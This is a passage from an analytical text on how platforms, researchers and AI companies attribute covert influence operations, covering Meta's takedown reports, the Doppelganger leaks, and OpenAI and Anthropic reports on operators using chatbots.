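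Imitators can most easily copy the traces that everyone can see, such as language, profile pictures, hashtags or a posting schedule. They would find it much harder to get into RT's analytics account or pay for adverts from somebody else's bank account. An investigator should therefore give more weight to traces the operator probably didn't mean to leave, and ask who else could have produced the visible ones. In Alabama, the explanation came out because a newspaper obtained the project's own document, after public records had failed to settle the matter.

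## What platforms see and what they publish

Twitter's internal records could have shown more about Roy Moore's new followers than any public record did. A platform can see the device and internet connection behind each login, the phone number or email address used to register the account, who administers a page, and how an advertiser paid. These records can tie hundreds of accounts to one office even when their public posts have nothing in common. Platforms publish very little of this material, so readers of a takedown report usually learn the company's conclusion but see only a small part of the evidence.

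### Facebook's method

In July 2018, Facebook (now Meta) explained how it decides whom to name. In *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?*, Stamos (2018), then the company's chief security officer, distinguished linking activity to the group that carries it out from tying that group to a real-world sponsor. Stamos warned that tracing the IP address that registered an account usually isn't enough to do either. Operators rent commercial servers or work through computers they have hacked, so the owner of the address may be innocent.

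He then sorted the evidence into four kinds and said how far a company should rely on each:

- **Political motive.** An investigator compares what an operation seems to want with a state's known goals. Stamos thought Facebook should not comment publicly on a state's motives, because it lacks the intercepts, human sources and analysts that intelligence agencies have.
- **Coordination.** Here this means signs that two groups with separate infrastructure are working together. Coincidences happen, so sharing a secret, such as stolen data that nobody has yet published, is much stronger evidence than interacting in public.
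- **Tools, techniques and procedures.** These are an operator's working habits. Facebook would publish comparisons with earlier operations but did not plan to name anyone on this basis alone.
- **Technical forensics.** These are the traces an operation leaves in computer systems. When Facebook had high confidence in them, it would name the actor and inform the authorities, especially if a partner's independent information agreed.

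The method makes it easier for a company to name an operator than a sponsor, as Stamos's examples show. Facebook assessed with high confidence that the Internet Research Agency had run one of the two campaigns it found around the 2016 US election. Stamos reported only that most people in the public debate placed the Russian government's role in that campaign between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered" on Healey's scale. He more firmly rated the other campaign, in which Russian military intelligence had passed stolen emails to journalists, as "state-integrated". Facebook also had information from the US government for that campaign.

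### Why Facebook removed 32 Pages and named nobody

On the day Stamos published the method, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior without naming a group or country. The removed Pages and accounts included the network behind the 2018 demonstration that hundreds of real people had signed up to attend.

Facebook had some evidence that pointed to the Internet Research Agency. A known agency account had been an administrator of one of the Pages, and some of the network's techniques matched those the agency used in 2016 and 2017. Stamos considered the administrator link important but insufficient, because genuine political groups had also interacted with the agency's content in the past. The comparison is inexact, since administering a Page is a much closer connection than sharing a post, and these Pages were themselves deceptive. Still, it was only one link,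 and it could have had another explanation, such as an account that had changed hands. The matching techniques were weaker evidence because Facebook and others had publicly described them, so anybody could have copied them. The technical forensics did not support high confidence either.

The investigation was also short of time. Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, wrote three weeks later, in a post that now appears with Stamos's, that the company normally watches a network until it stops learning anything new. It had done this with a campaign linked to Russian military intelligence, which it removed the day he wrote. It removed the 32 Pages sooner because an event was approaching. The lack of a named actor may therefore be due as much to the early removal as to how well the operators hid.

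Facebook could act without knowing who was behind the accounts because its rule is about deception. If one person runs five accounts that claim to be five different American activists, the accounts break the rule regardless of where that person lives or who pays. Facebook restated this principle in 2019, when Gleicher wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that the company acts on behaviour, "not based on who the actors behind it are or what they say".

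Identity still mattered in some cases. In April 2018 Facebook had removed accounts and Pages "solely because they were controlled by the IRA", the Internet Research Agency. Under the policy Gleicher announced, the company would also permanently ban any organisation that existed mainly to run manipulation campaigns. If a foreign actor or a government was behind a network, Facebook would remove the network and everything else belonging to the people and organisations responsible. Facebook therefore needed proof of deception to remove a network and proof of identity to decide how far the removal should reach.

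### How Meta attributed Endless Mayfly

Meta's most detailed recent attribution concerns an Iranian operation that ran false news sites and posed as journalists and students. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called it Endless Mayfly in 2019 and judged with moderate confidence that Iran or an actor aligned with Iran was behind it. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published in December, went further and named the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a propaganda group that the US government has sanctioned as owned or controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

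IUVM was not a new suspect. FireEye had linked it to the Iranian government in 2018, according to Pamment and Smith. What Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) presents as an updated attribution is the claim that this one organisation was behind a series of networks. They run from Liberty Front Press, which Facebook removed in 2018, to websites aimed at the 2024 US election. Meta connected them in four steps:

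1. **Shared hosting.** For years the websites relied on one small Iranian hosting provider and a narrow range of IP addresses.
2. **A joint move.** In early 2024 many of the sites moved at the same time to a new set of addresses. Meta thinks the operators wanted to get away from addresses that investigators already knew. By moving together, they revealed which sites belonged together.
3. **A rare pattern.** The newer sites used WordPress, a common program for building websites, and shared analytics tags, plugins and the layout of the footer. Meta searched the public web for the pattern and found it exceedingly rare.
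4. **A web designer.** The same search led to an Iranian web designer. Meta recognised the designer as the operator of a core part of the original Liberty Front Press network.

Using a small Iranian provider is a better clue to who ran a site than the address of fondfbr.ru, which about 1,700 sites shared. But it mainly suggests that the operators were in Iran, since other Iranian customers would have chosen the provider too.

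The joint move could be much stronger evidence. If each of ten unrelated websites has a 5% chance of changing its address in a given month, and each owner decides separately, the chance that all ten do so in the same month is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If the hosting company had replaced its own servers, however, all the sites it hosted would have moved together, whoever owned them. An investigator can test this by checking whether the company's other customers moved too, but Meta does not report such a comparison.

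The website pattern could also be innocent, because a designer may use the same template for unrelated clients. The fourth step largely resolves this objection, since a designer who had also run part of the earlier network was more than a supplier. Outsiders can look for the website pattern themselves, but they have to rely on Meta's account of what the designer did on Facebook.

The chain is good evidence that one Iranian group was behind the successive networks, but less complete evidence that the group was IUVM. Meta refers to corroborating evidence from its own investigations and public sources, but the steps it describes end with the designer, and it does not explain how it connected the designer to IUVM. FireEye's earlier finding helps fill this gap. FireEye alerted Facebook to the Iranian network in July 2018, so at least that finding did not start with Facebook.

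### What the wording commits Meta to

Few takedown reports describe the evidence this fully. The table compares six shorter entries from the December 2025 report and Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers the first half of that year and was published in March. The last column lists only evidence about who was responsible.

| Network | Date of report | Meta's wording | Evidence that Meta describes |
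|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist pages aimed at Pakistanis | March 2026 | "Attributed to" the Pakistani military's media wing | Adverts paid for mostly in Pakistani rupees |
| Pro-Russian pages in about 20 countries | March 2026 | "With high confidence" to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator | The firm's history of government-related contracts; an earlier Meta report on it |
| Pages supporting a party in Moldova | December 2025 | "Direct links to individuals associated with" the executive committee of Gagauzia, a Moldovan region | Possible use of the committee's infrastructure |
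| Fake Polish personas | December 2025 | "Direct links to an individual based in Poland" | Operators also promoted their own real profiles |
| False local news pages in Africa | December 2025 | Freelancers "likely working on behalf of individuals in Russia" | Near-identical adverts, often within two days of each other; the same disguised spellings |
| Two French-language news brands in Africa | December 2025 | A freelancer in Cameroon "likely working on behalf of employees of RT" | RT staff in the videos; RT-branded posts; links to a network removed in 2023 |

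The attribution with the strongest wording does not have the most published evidence. Meta names the Pakistani military's media wing, Inter-Services Public Relations, without qualification. It describes in detail how the operators posed as journalists and activists from the province of Balochistan. This shows deception but not that the military was responsible, and payments in rupees could have come from many people in Pakistan. The attribution may well be right, since Meta had reported an earlier Pakistani network in April 2019 and its internal records may leave little doubt. But readers can't confirm it from the published evidence, so accepting it means trusting Meta.

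The "likely" in the African cases has better evidence behind it, but that evidence supports a narrower claim. The freelancers ran their pages separately in at least eight countries, yet they placed the same or slightly altered adverts and disguised words in the same way, as in "fr@nce" and "4ng0la". Meta infers that someone was instructing them all through channels outside its platforms. This is reasonable, since independent freelancers would be unlikely to choose the same misspellings, but it does not show that the instructions came from Russia. The adverts' themes suggest that they did, but the themes are contextual evidence.

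These cases also show that operators can get around a platform's best evidence by hiring local people. The login records of a freelancer in Nigeria, for example, lead only to the freelancer. Many of these people had real accounts and real businesses as social media managers, and in most cases Meta had no evidence that they knew who their client was. It removed them because they had dodged its checks on political adverts and used fake accounts to return after earlier removals. If more operators do this, platforms will still be able to find the accounts, but they will trace them to the sponsor less often.

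The network in the Polish entry criticised the mayor of Warsaw and the government, and promoted the opposition Law and Justice party. Meta traced it to an individual in Poland and did not say that the party ordered it, paid for it or knew about it, so the entry is not proof that Law and Justice ran the network. In the Moldovan case Meta drew a closer link to a public body, but the phrase "individuals associated with" leaves open whether the committee approved the work.

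A platform's attribution can become firmer as its investigation continues. In August 2022, Meta and Twitter removed overlapping networks that promoted American views of Russia, China and Iran abroad. According to The Record, a news site that covers cybersecurity, Meta identified the United States as the country of origin, while Twitter gave the "presumptive" origin as the United States and Great Britain. Neither company named an actor. Three months later, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) described links to "individuals associated with the US military". Anyone who quotes a takedown announcement should check whether the company has since revised its attribution.

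Some details in these entries, such as payment currency, are weak evidence of origin because operators can choose them. A Russian network that Meta removed in 2026 paid for adverts mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Technical traces are better evidence, but Meta seldom says which ones it used. For an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts, it wrote only that "signals" had linked the activity to individuals in Iran, even though the operators hid their location with proxies and used devices with no identifying history.

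The reports also give follower counts and advertising budgets, which people sometimes quote as measures of effect. In the first African case, about 621,400 accounts followed the pages, and the network spent about $107,300 on adverts. A Russian operation aimed at Moldova had 146 followers and spent $24. A network that small can hardly have changed anything, but the larger figures do not show that the African pages had an effect, because followers can be fake or inactive and nobody measured what the real ones believed before and after. Both networks appear in the same report under the same policy, so a headline such as "Meta removes Russian influence operation" could describe either.

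### How many takedowns name somebody

Pamment and Smith found a clear attribution in about two thirds of the Disinfodex entries they examined. Those attributions often stopped at an intermediary. Public relations firms were the largest group, followed by media organisations at 18% and organisations associated with Yevgeny Prigozhin at 15%. Political parties made up 13%, militaries and intelligence agencies together another 13%, and governments only 7%. Pamment and Smith add that the platforms usually published no supporting technical data and few details that anyone could cross-check.

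The two-thirds figure probably overstates how often platforms can identify an operator. Twitter's archive listed only operations that the company could attribute to a state, so it left out investigations that found no state actor. The effect on the total is modest, since Twitter accounted for only about one in seven of the campaigns that platforms had disclosed by August 2021. Other companies' lists may also leave out investigations that failed to identify an operator.

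Databases can also make an attribution sound firmer than it was. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an unofficial website, lists 214 operations that Meta reported between April 2018 and the end of 2025. It classifies the 32 Pages of July 2018 as foreign or government interference that originated in Russia, with the actor "Unknown (IRA-linked bad actors)". Facebook said at the time that it was not naming any country, so a count of Russian operations based on this table would include one that Facebook had not attributed to Russia.

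### What outsiders can check

Twitter did the most to let outsiders examine its work. In October 2018 it announced an archive of operations found since 2016, which the detection studies described earlier relied on. Anyone could download a version that hid some identifying details, and researchers could apply for the full one.

The archive exposed at least one error. In February 2019, Twitter corrected an earlier disclosure that had wrongly connected 228 accounts to Russia, and it now associated them more confidently with Venezuela. Yoel Roth, who worked on the problem at Twitter, credited an independent researcher with spotting the first inconsistency, according to François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. The accounts were still part of an operation, but the error shows that a platform can name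 the wrong state even with access to its own records.

Most outside research on the archive described operations without testing who ran them. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, used each dataset to find how much of the activity was retweeting, which hashtags and websites the accounts promoted, and when they posted, but the datasets did not contain the login records that had led Twitter to a particular government. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* likewise examined topics and tactics. For the Chinese dataset, which had 23,750 accounts and 348,608 tweets, Stanford reported the link to the Chinese state as Twitter's attribution.

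In June 2022 Meta gave the Stanford Internet Observatory only part of the activity of a network of 259 Facebook profiles, 42 Pages and 107 Instagram accounts. Stanford found that the posts fell into three topic clusters. Meta itself linked the whole network to Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm. From the posts alone, Stanford might have concluded that there were three unrelated operations.

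Twitter no longer adds new operations to its archive. In 2022 it began sharing data with a consortium of approved researchers instead, and its labels for networks became vaguer. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* describes a five-account network that Twitter called only MENA3 in its release notes, after the Middle East and North Africa. Twitter began investigating the network after a tip from another company. The consortium stalled after Elon Musk bought Twitter later in 2022.

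Meta now gives approved researchers access to its Influence Operations Research Archive, which holds posts from removed networks that were public before the removal. It also publishes lists of technical indicators, such as web domains, on GitHub, where anyone can use them. An investigator can look up who registered a listed domain or search other sites for its analytics tag. This can produce evidence that does not depend on Meta's conclusion, although Meta still chose the starting point. Neither the archive nor the lists contain the private records behind most of Meta's attributions.

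Platforms have reasons to withhold evidence. Login records contain personal data, and some accounts in a removed network may belong to real people whom the operators misled or hired. Publishing the signals that gave an operation away also shows its operators what to change. Stamos expected the Internet Research Agency to adapt after Facebook named it, and Endless Mayfly's operators will probably drop the footer that Meta described. These reasons justify withholding some evidence from the public, but they are weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

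### What the takedown reports leave out

François and douek studied how this kind of reporting developed after 2016 and found that the companies were counting different things. The table shows the situation in August 2021.

| Company | What it reported | What it published | When it named an actor | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Networks in which fake accounts were central, whoever ran them | Descriptions, totals and sample posts, with more data for chosen researchers | When it had high confidence | 157 |
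| Google | "Coordinated influence operation campaigns", which it never precisely defined | A sentence or two and a total | Sometimes, with no stated standard | 65 |
| Twitter | Operations it could reliably attribute to a state | Accounts and posts | When it could do so reliably | 38 |

Facebook's total is the largest, but its definition was broader than Twitter's, so the total does not show that Facebook had the most influence operations. Facebook reported American campaigns connected to Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, and to Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump. Both campaigns had also used other platforms, but neither appeared in Google's or Twitter's lists. Google and Twitter both reported a Chinese operation that researchers call Spamouflage, which Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior did not include at the time.

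The choice of category also affects what the public learns. If a company files a network under influence operations, it publishes a description and perhaps the posts. If it files the same network under spam, it only counts the accounts in a total of millions. François and douek argue that this gives companies a reason to use the first label when they want to look vigilant and the second when they want to avoid questions. They do not show that any company chose a label for this reason, and outsiders could hardly find out. They argue that a rise in reported takedowns could come from more operations, better detection or a change in labelling, and that readers cannot tell which from the reports.

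A missing entry in a platform's public record proves even less than a published one. Facebook said its monthly reports covered every network it had removed under the policy, but François and douek point out that nobody outside the company could verify this. When they finished writing, Twitter had added nothing to its archive for about eight months, though it had acted against at least one Russian-linked campaign that the archive omitted. Meta still says it aims to report comprehensively on these networks, but it now reports twice a year, so a takedown may remain unpublished for months. The lack of a Meta report is therefore evidence of neither innocence nor a cover-up.

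Governments also influence the record. In 2020 Facebook removed a network run by "individuals associated with the French military" that criticised Russian activity in Africa. François and douek cite Politico's finding that the French government had meanwhile been sending Facebook evidence of Russian campaigns there. Even if the tips were accurate, when only one side supplies leads, the published takedowns will show more of the other side's operations. Stamos's colleague Nathaniel Gleicher wrote in 2018 that Facebook vets such tips and does its own investigation, which guards against false accusations but does not correct the imbalance in leads.

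Operators may want a platform to expose them. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency published a manifesto boasting that it decided who won and lost. François and douek describe this as an attempt to gain influence by seeming powerful, a tactic known as "perception hacking". An operator's claim of success is therefore poor evidence of effect, and a takedown report that repeats it without figures can help the operator.

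François and douek want companies either to disclose every campaign that meets their definition or to explain what they leave out. That would make the counts more useful, but it would not let a reader check an individual attribution. For that, Meta would need to say what kind of evidence it had for each named actor and how confident it was. Of the six entries compared above, only the one on Ruposters includes a confidence level.

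### AI in the removed networks

The most recent reports also describe a change in how operations produce content. In December 2025, Meta wrote that many of the hostile networks it removed were at least testing AI. In its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) for the second half of the year, published in August 2026, Meta reported that every network in the section on coordinated inauthentic behavior had used generative AI in some form it could identify. These included new campaigns by the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation.

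Some networks used AI only for profile pictures, while others used it throughout their operations. A Russian network invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute, supposedly based in Israel. It gave its fictitious analysts AI-generated portraits and matching videos in which they spoke to the camera, and it placed research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic sites. A commercial operation in Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, connected its accounts to an AI company's software, which wrote comments to suit each post. Meta thinks it worked for several clients.

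Software that writes a new comment each time leaves no identical posts for researchers to find. Meta maintains that detection based on behaviour still works. It says it identified the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and connections between accounts, and that AI-written text cannot completely hide these. This is plausible, because the wording of a comment does not change which device logs in, when accounts were created or which pages they all promote.

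The networks Meta has removed cannot show how well its detection of behavioural signals works, because they are only the ones it caught. Whether its methods find 90 of 100 active operations or only 20, Meta can truthfully report that behavioural signals exposed every network it removed. Estimating the share it misses would require checking whether its systems had already flagged operations that somebody else discovered first.

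The reports contain two cases of this kind. Meta found the Burke Institute network after reviewing information from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and it began investigating the Pakistani network after a tip from an unnamed company. Meta does not say whether its own systems had already detected either network. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that AI companies can have evidence of operations that social media platforms lack. Meta also told OpenAI about a Russian network aimed at Africa, and OpenAI then investigated and removed the network's accounts from its own service.

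AI-generated content is not enough to identify a fake account. Meta found that every network it removed used AI, but many ordinary people use it too. Where genuine accounts far outnumber fake ones, most accounts with AI-generated pictures may be genuine. For the same reason, a good bot detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

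## Leaked files and AI chat logs

Login records can tie a set of accounts to one office, but they rarely contain the client's instructions. Those are in the operators' paperwork, such as contracts, campaign plans, meeting notes and progress reports. Outsiders can read this paperwork when somebody leaks it or when investigators quote it in court. AI companies have recently become another source, because operators use chatbots to draft and translate their work and the companies can see what they type.

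Leaked files and AI chat logs can show who ordered the work, who paid for it and what they wanted, which outside observers otherwise have to infer. But the people who wrote them deceive others for a living, and often write to impress a boss or a client.

### The Doppelganger case

Doppelganger is a Russian operation that clones the websites of real news outlets. In September 2022, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues exposed it in *Doppelganger*, a report for EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation. They found clones of at least 17 outlets, including Bild, The Guardian and the Italian news agency Ansa. The operators had bought domains that resembled the real ones, copied the sites' designs and added fake articles, videos and polls.

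A clone of Der Spiegel had an address ending in .ltd instead of .de, according to ISD's *Pro-Kremlin Network Impersonates Legitimate Websites and Floods Social Media with Lies*. The clones' homepages redirected to the real outlets, so a reader who cut a link back to the homepage to check it would have landed on the genuine site. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* examined the technical infrastructure and listed more than 50 domains.

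The counterfeit copies of newspapers left little doubt about the deception, but EU DisinfoLab described those responsible only as "Russia-based", the least precise level of attribution.

Meta removed the network's accounts and, before the end of 2022, named two Russian firms as the operators, Structura (an IT company) and the Social Design Agency (an IT and public relations company). It did not name a client, and readers had to take the attribution largely on trust. In July 2023 the EU sanctioned seven people and five organisations over the operation, including both firms. EU DisinfoLab (2024) says that reports by Meta and by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, prompted the sanctions, so they may have added little new evidence for the attribution.

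On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department moved against 32 of the operation's domains, which the operators had leased from American companies, according to Media Freedom Rapid Response's *Actions must be taken to address mass pro-Russian spoofing*. The FBI's affidavit had to show only probable cause, but it went much further than Meta had. In it, the FBI said that Structura, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog worked under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration, particularly its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. The FBI quoted planning documents and notes of meetings between Kremlin officials and Ilya Gambashidze, the head of the Social Design Agency. Such notes are direct evidence of a sponsor. If they are genuine, they put Doppelganger at about "state-ordered" on Healey's scale, which public posts alone could hardly establish.

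Later that month, European news organisations reported on a leak of the agency's internal files. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) used more than 3,000 of the documents to assess the agency's capabilities. For the first time, people outside governments and platforms could study the operation through its own internal documents.

The leak and the affidavit are only partly independent, because both rely on the agency's internal documents, and the FBI and the journalists may have had some of the same files. Meta had reached its conclusion about two years earlier, so its agreement with the documents is stronger evidence than the agreement between the leak and the affidavit.

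Meta's attribution to the Social Design Agency has therefore held up well. The leaked files are less direct evidence about Structura, since they came from the Social Design Agency. The later records also show that Meta's public account was incomplete. It named neither ANO Dialog nor the client, though Meta may have known more than it published.

### Doppelganger's offshoots in 2026

Meta reported in August 2026 that Doppelganger's activity on its platforms had stopped suddenly in late January and returned in March, when it targeted Hungary before that country's election. By late May it was targeting France and Germany again. Meanwhile, the same actors had started smaller campaigns that worked differently. One that Meta linked to the Social Design Agency promoted supposed local news brands in the EU and Ukraine. It had about 1,300 followers on its Pages and sent readers through complex redirects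 like those Doppelganger had used earlier.

Meta attributed two other networks to ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019. One supported the "Strong Armenia" party before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. ANO Dialog ran the other with a Russian public relations firm. That network published loaded opinion surveys under the name of a fictitious research institute in Moldova, then advertised the results as if they were statistics.

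Meta's published evidence connecting ANO Dialog to Doppelganger is weaker than the evidence against the Social Design Agency. Meta cites the Justice Department's attribution, similar redirects, and a contractor that worked for both Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network. But a contractor can serve unrelated clients, and anybody can copy a redirect. Without the Justice Department's affidavit, these overlaps would justify little more than suspicion. Meta's case therefore relies partly on the Justice Department's attribution, although Meta's private records may contain better evidence.

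### What a leaked file can prove

A leak can be a forgery, or a genuine file with a few forged lines. In 2017 Citizen Lab showed that hackers had stolen documents from the journalist David Satter and altered one before publishing it, so that he appeared to be paying for criticism of the Russian government. Fabricating leaks has become easier. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that a Russian operation OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had used ChatGPT to create fake "leaked" documents, some of which circulated online.

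A good way to test leaked files is to compare them with evidence collected before the leak. The Social Design Agency's files contained 480 screenshots from Facebook's Ads Manager, where advertisers see their results. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined these with more than 8,000 adverts that researchers had already detected. It estimated that the agency's adverts drew over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000 in the EU after the sanctions of July 2023.

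CheckFirst made the comparison to measure the campaign, but it can also help authenticate the leak. A forger could have copied the adverts from Facebook's public library but would have had to invent the click counts, which Meta could check against its own records. Details that were public before the leak are poor tests of authenticity because a forger could have known them.

A genuine leak can also mislead by omission. Whoever copied the files chose what to take and what to release, often for reasons nobody else knows. A government or party that doesn't appear in 3,000 documents may still have been a client.

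The files are also better evidence of what the agency wanted than of what it achieved. Cardiff University's *Little Grey Men* compares possible plans for Germany, Poland and Serbia and finds patterns in how they were constructed. A plan shows intent, but the agency may never have carried it out. The people who write progress reports want the contract renewed, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Thomas Rid, a political scientist who read the leaked files, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the agency exaggerated its results. It even presented Western exposés of its work as proof of success. When EU DisinfoLab first exposed the operation, it said that public data raised doubts about how well the operation was working.

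### What AI companies see

Doppelganger's operators were also early users of ChatGPT. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had closed the accounts of several operations, including Doppelganger, and found that its services had not significantly increased their audiences.

A social media platform has an operation's finished posts and the accounts that published them, while an AI company has the instructions and drafts that came before, often in the operator's own language and sometimes with the reason for the task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators behind the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that Meta also removed, wrote their instructions in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One of them generated logos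 for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. Someone who read only the channels would have had little reason to connect them all.

But OpenAI can see only what passes through its own models. None of the articles on the institute's website came from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Online traces also suggested that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

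### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations whose accounts the company had closed. OpenAI called the Russian one Dark Clark, after a fake persona, Mia Clark. According to a news blog, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content. The logs therefore contained reports of a kind that outsiders usually see only after a leak.

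Some of the reports concerned the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. Because the operators discussed its pay scales and whom to hire and fire, OpenAI concluded that they probably controlled the center and were not just observers or employees (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The inference is strong, since outsiders seldom set an organisation's wages. The center's researchers in Latin America apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the center had published, many with original research, so its output alone would have revealed little about who controlled it.

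The logs also helped explain events that had looked local. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory causes friction between Ukraine and Poland. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a comment from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the findings gave more information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

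OpenAI did not have to rely on the operators for the evidence in the press stories. But the claim that some schools obeyed and sent back photographs comes from the operators' own reports, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned readers not to accept their claims of impact at face value.

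OpenAI did not name an agency or company as the operator. The users mostly wrote in Russian, appeared to be in Russia and connected through VPNs. OpenAI raised a possible link to Politology, a network that grew out of Prigozhin's operations, for two reasons. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, and they had claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to it, such as a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Leaked documents published in February 2026 suggest that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, now controls Politology.

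OpenAI was right to leave the question open. A member of Politology might ask a chatbot about Politology, but so might a rival or a contractor who wanted work from it. The claims of credit are weak evidence because these operators are known to have claimed other people's work. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, left out this uncertainty and stated that, according to the researchers, Politology had carried out the campaign.

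OpenAI rated Dark Clark at category 5 on the Breakout Scale, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. The scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI, runs from 1 to 6 and ranks operations by how far their content spreads, from one platform to several, then into news media and on to public figures. The rating rests partly on fact-checks and official denials. In Bolivia, for example, the government denied a fake recording in which a water company employee said the company was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. A denial is good evidence that a story circulated widely enough to worry officials, but it does not show how many people believed it.

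### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and pitched editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches and draft internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. It also found batches of social media comments, which drew few views or replies.

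The users mostly wrote in Persian, and their accounts appeared to originate in Iran. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a hired commercial firm, but it could not identify the firm. This attribution is less precise than the label "Iranian influence campaign" suggests. If a firm did the work, its client could be part of the Iranian state, a private supporter of it, or somebody else.

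OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities but did not publicly name the outlets. This spares deceived editors embarrassment but makes the impact harder to check. OpenAI rated the articles at category 4 and the comments at category 2, and said one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. Follower counts don't measure readership, and some of the placements were easy to get. NPR identified two of the outlets as Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos staff do not review posts in that section before they appear, so an article there is closer to a blog post than to a report an editor chose to publish.

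### Operators who name their employer

AI companies can sometimes make a much firmer attribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers influence operations that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares four of them.

| Operation | What Anthropic found | What it concluded about the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda campaigns by three Iranian accounts | The users repeatedly named their institutions and roles; documents had official branding | The users worked within or for three named state propaganda institutions |
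| Campaign against Iran's government | Committee approvals and the phrase "per our contract"; at least four people worked for media of an Iranian opposition group | Links to the group; central direction likely, but its extent unverified |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person used 29 accounts and wrote that nobody knew the news was fake | No proof that the Awami League, the party it promoted, directed or funded it |
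| Political posts in Kenya | Requests for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked spontaneous; the same template advertised shops | "Plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition; no organisation identified |

The Iranian users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then told Claude where they worked. Someone who wants a planning document for a ministry has to say which ministry it is for, and a false answer would spoil the document. Anthropic also checked the users' roles against public sources, which matters because users can ask a chatbot to role-play or to write on behalf of an organisation they don't belong to.

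In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic had unusually direct evidence that the operator meant to deceive people, but nothing that connected him or her to a party. The logs may contain no trace of a sponsor because the operator worked alone, but they would look much the same if a sponsor had given instructions by telephone.

Statements in chat logs may also become less reliable as operators learn that AI companies read and publish them. Someone who wanted to frame Iran could write prompts in Persian and mention an Iranian ministry, much as the Alabama project was designed to look Russian. Logs are most convincing when they record many ordinary details over a long period, such as wages, deadlines and corrections from managers, because these are harder to fake than one incriminating sentence.

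### Checking a company's account of its logs

Outsiders cannot read the logs that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. The companies decide which operations to report and which messages to quote. A reader therefore has to trust that the quoted messages are typical and that the company has not left out any that point to a different actor.

Parts of a report can still be checked against outside evidence. After the Burke Institute report, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that the institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. This confirms that the institute was deceptive, but not that Russians ran it. Anthropic similarly found that a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, matched text from Claude word for word. The match shows where the text ended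 up, but only Anthropic can confirm who asked for it.

The best outside check so far came from two invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, dated April and May and for a little over €20 each. All Eyes on Wagner published their details in July in *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). The email addresses on the invoices led to Artur Tevosyan, whom the group identifies as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. The group gave the details to OpenAI, which matched them to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used mainly to translate and summarise press reviews about that country, and suspended the accounts.

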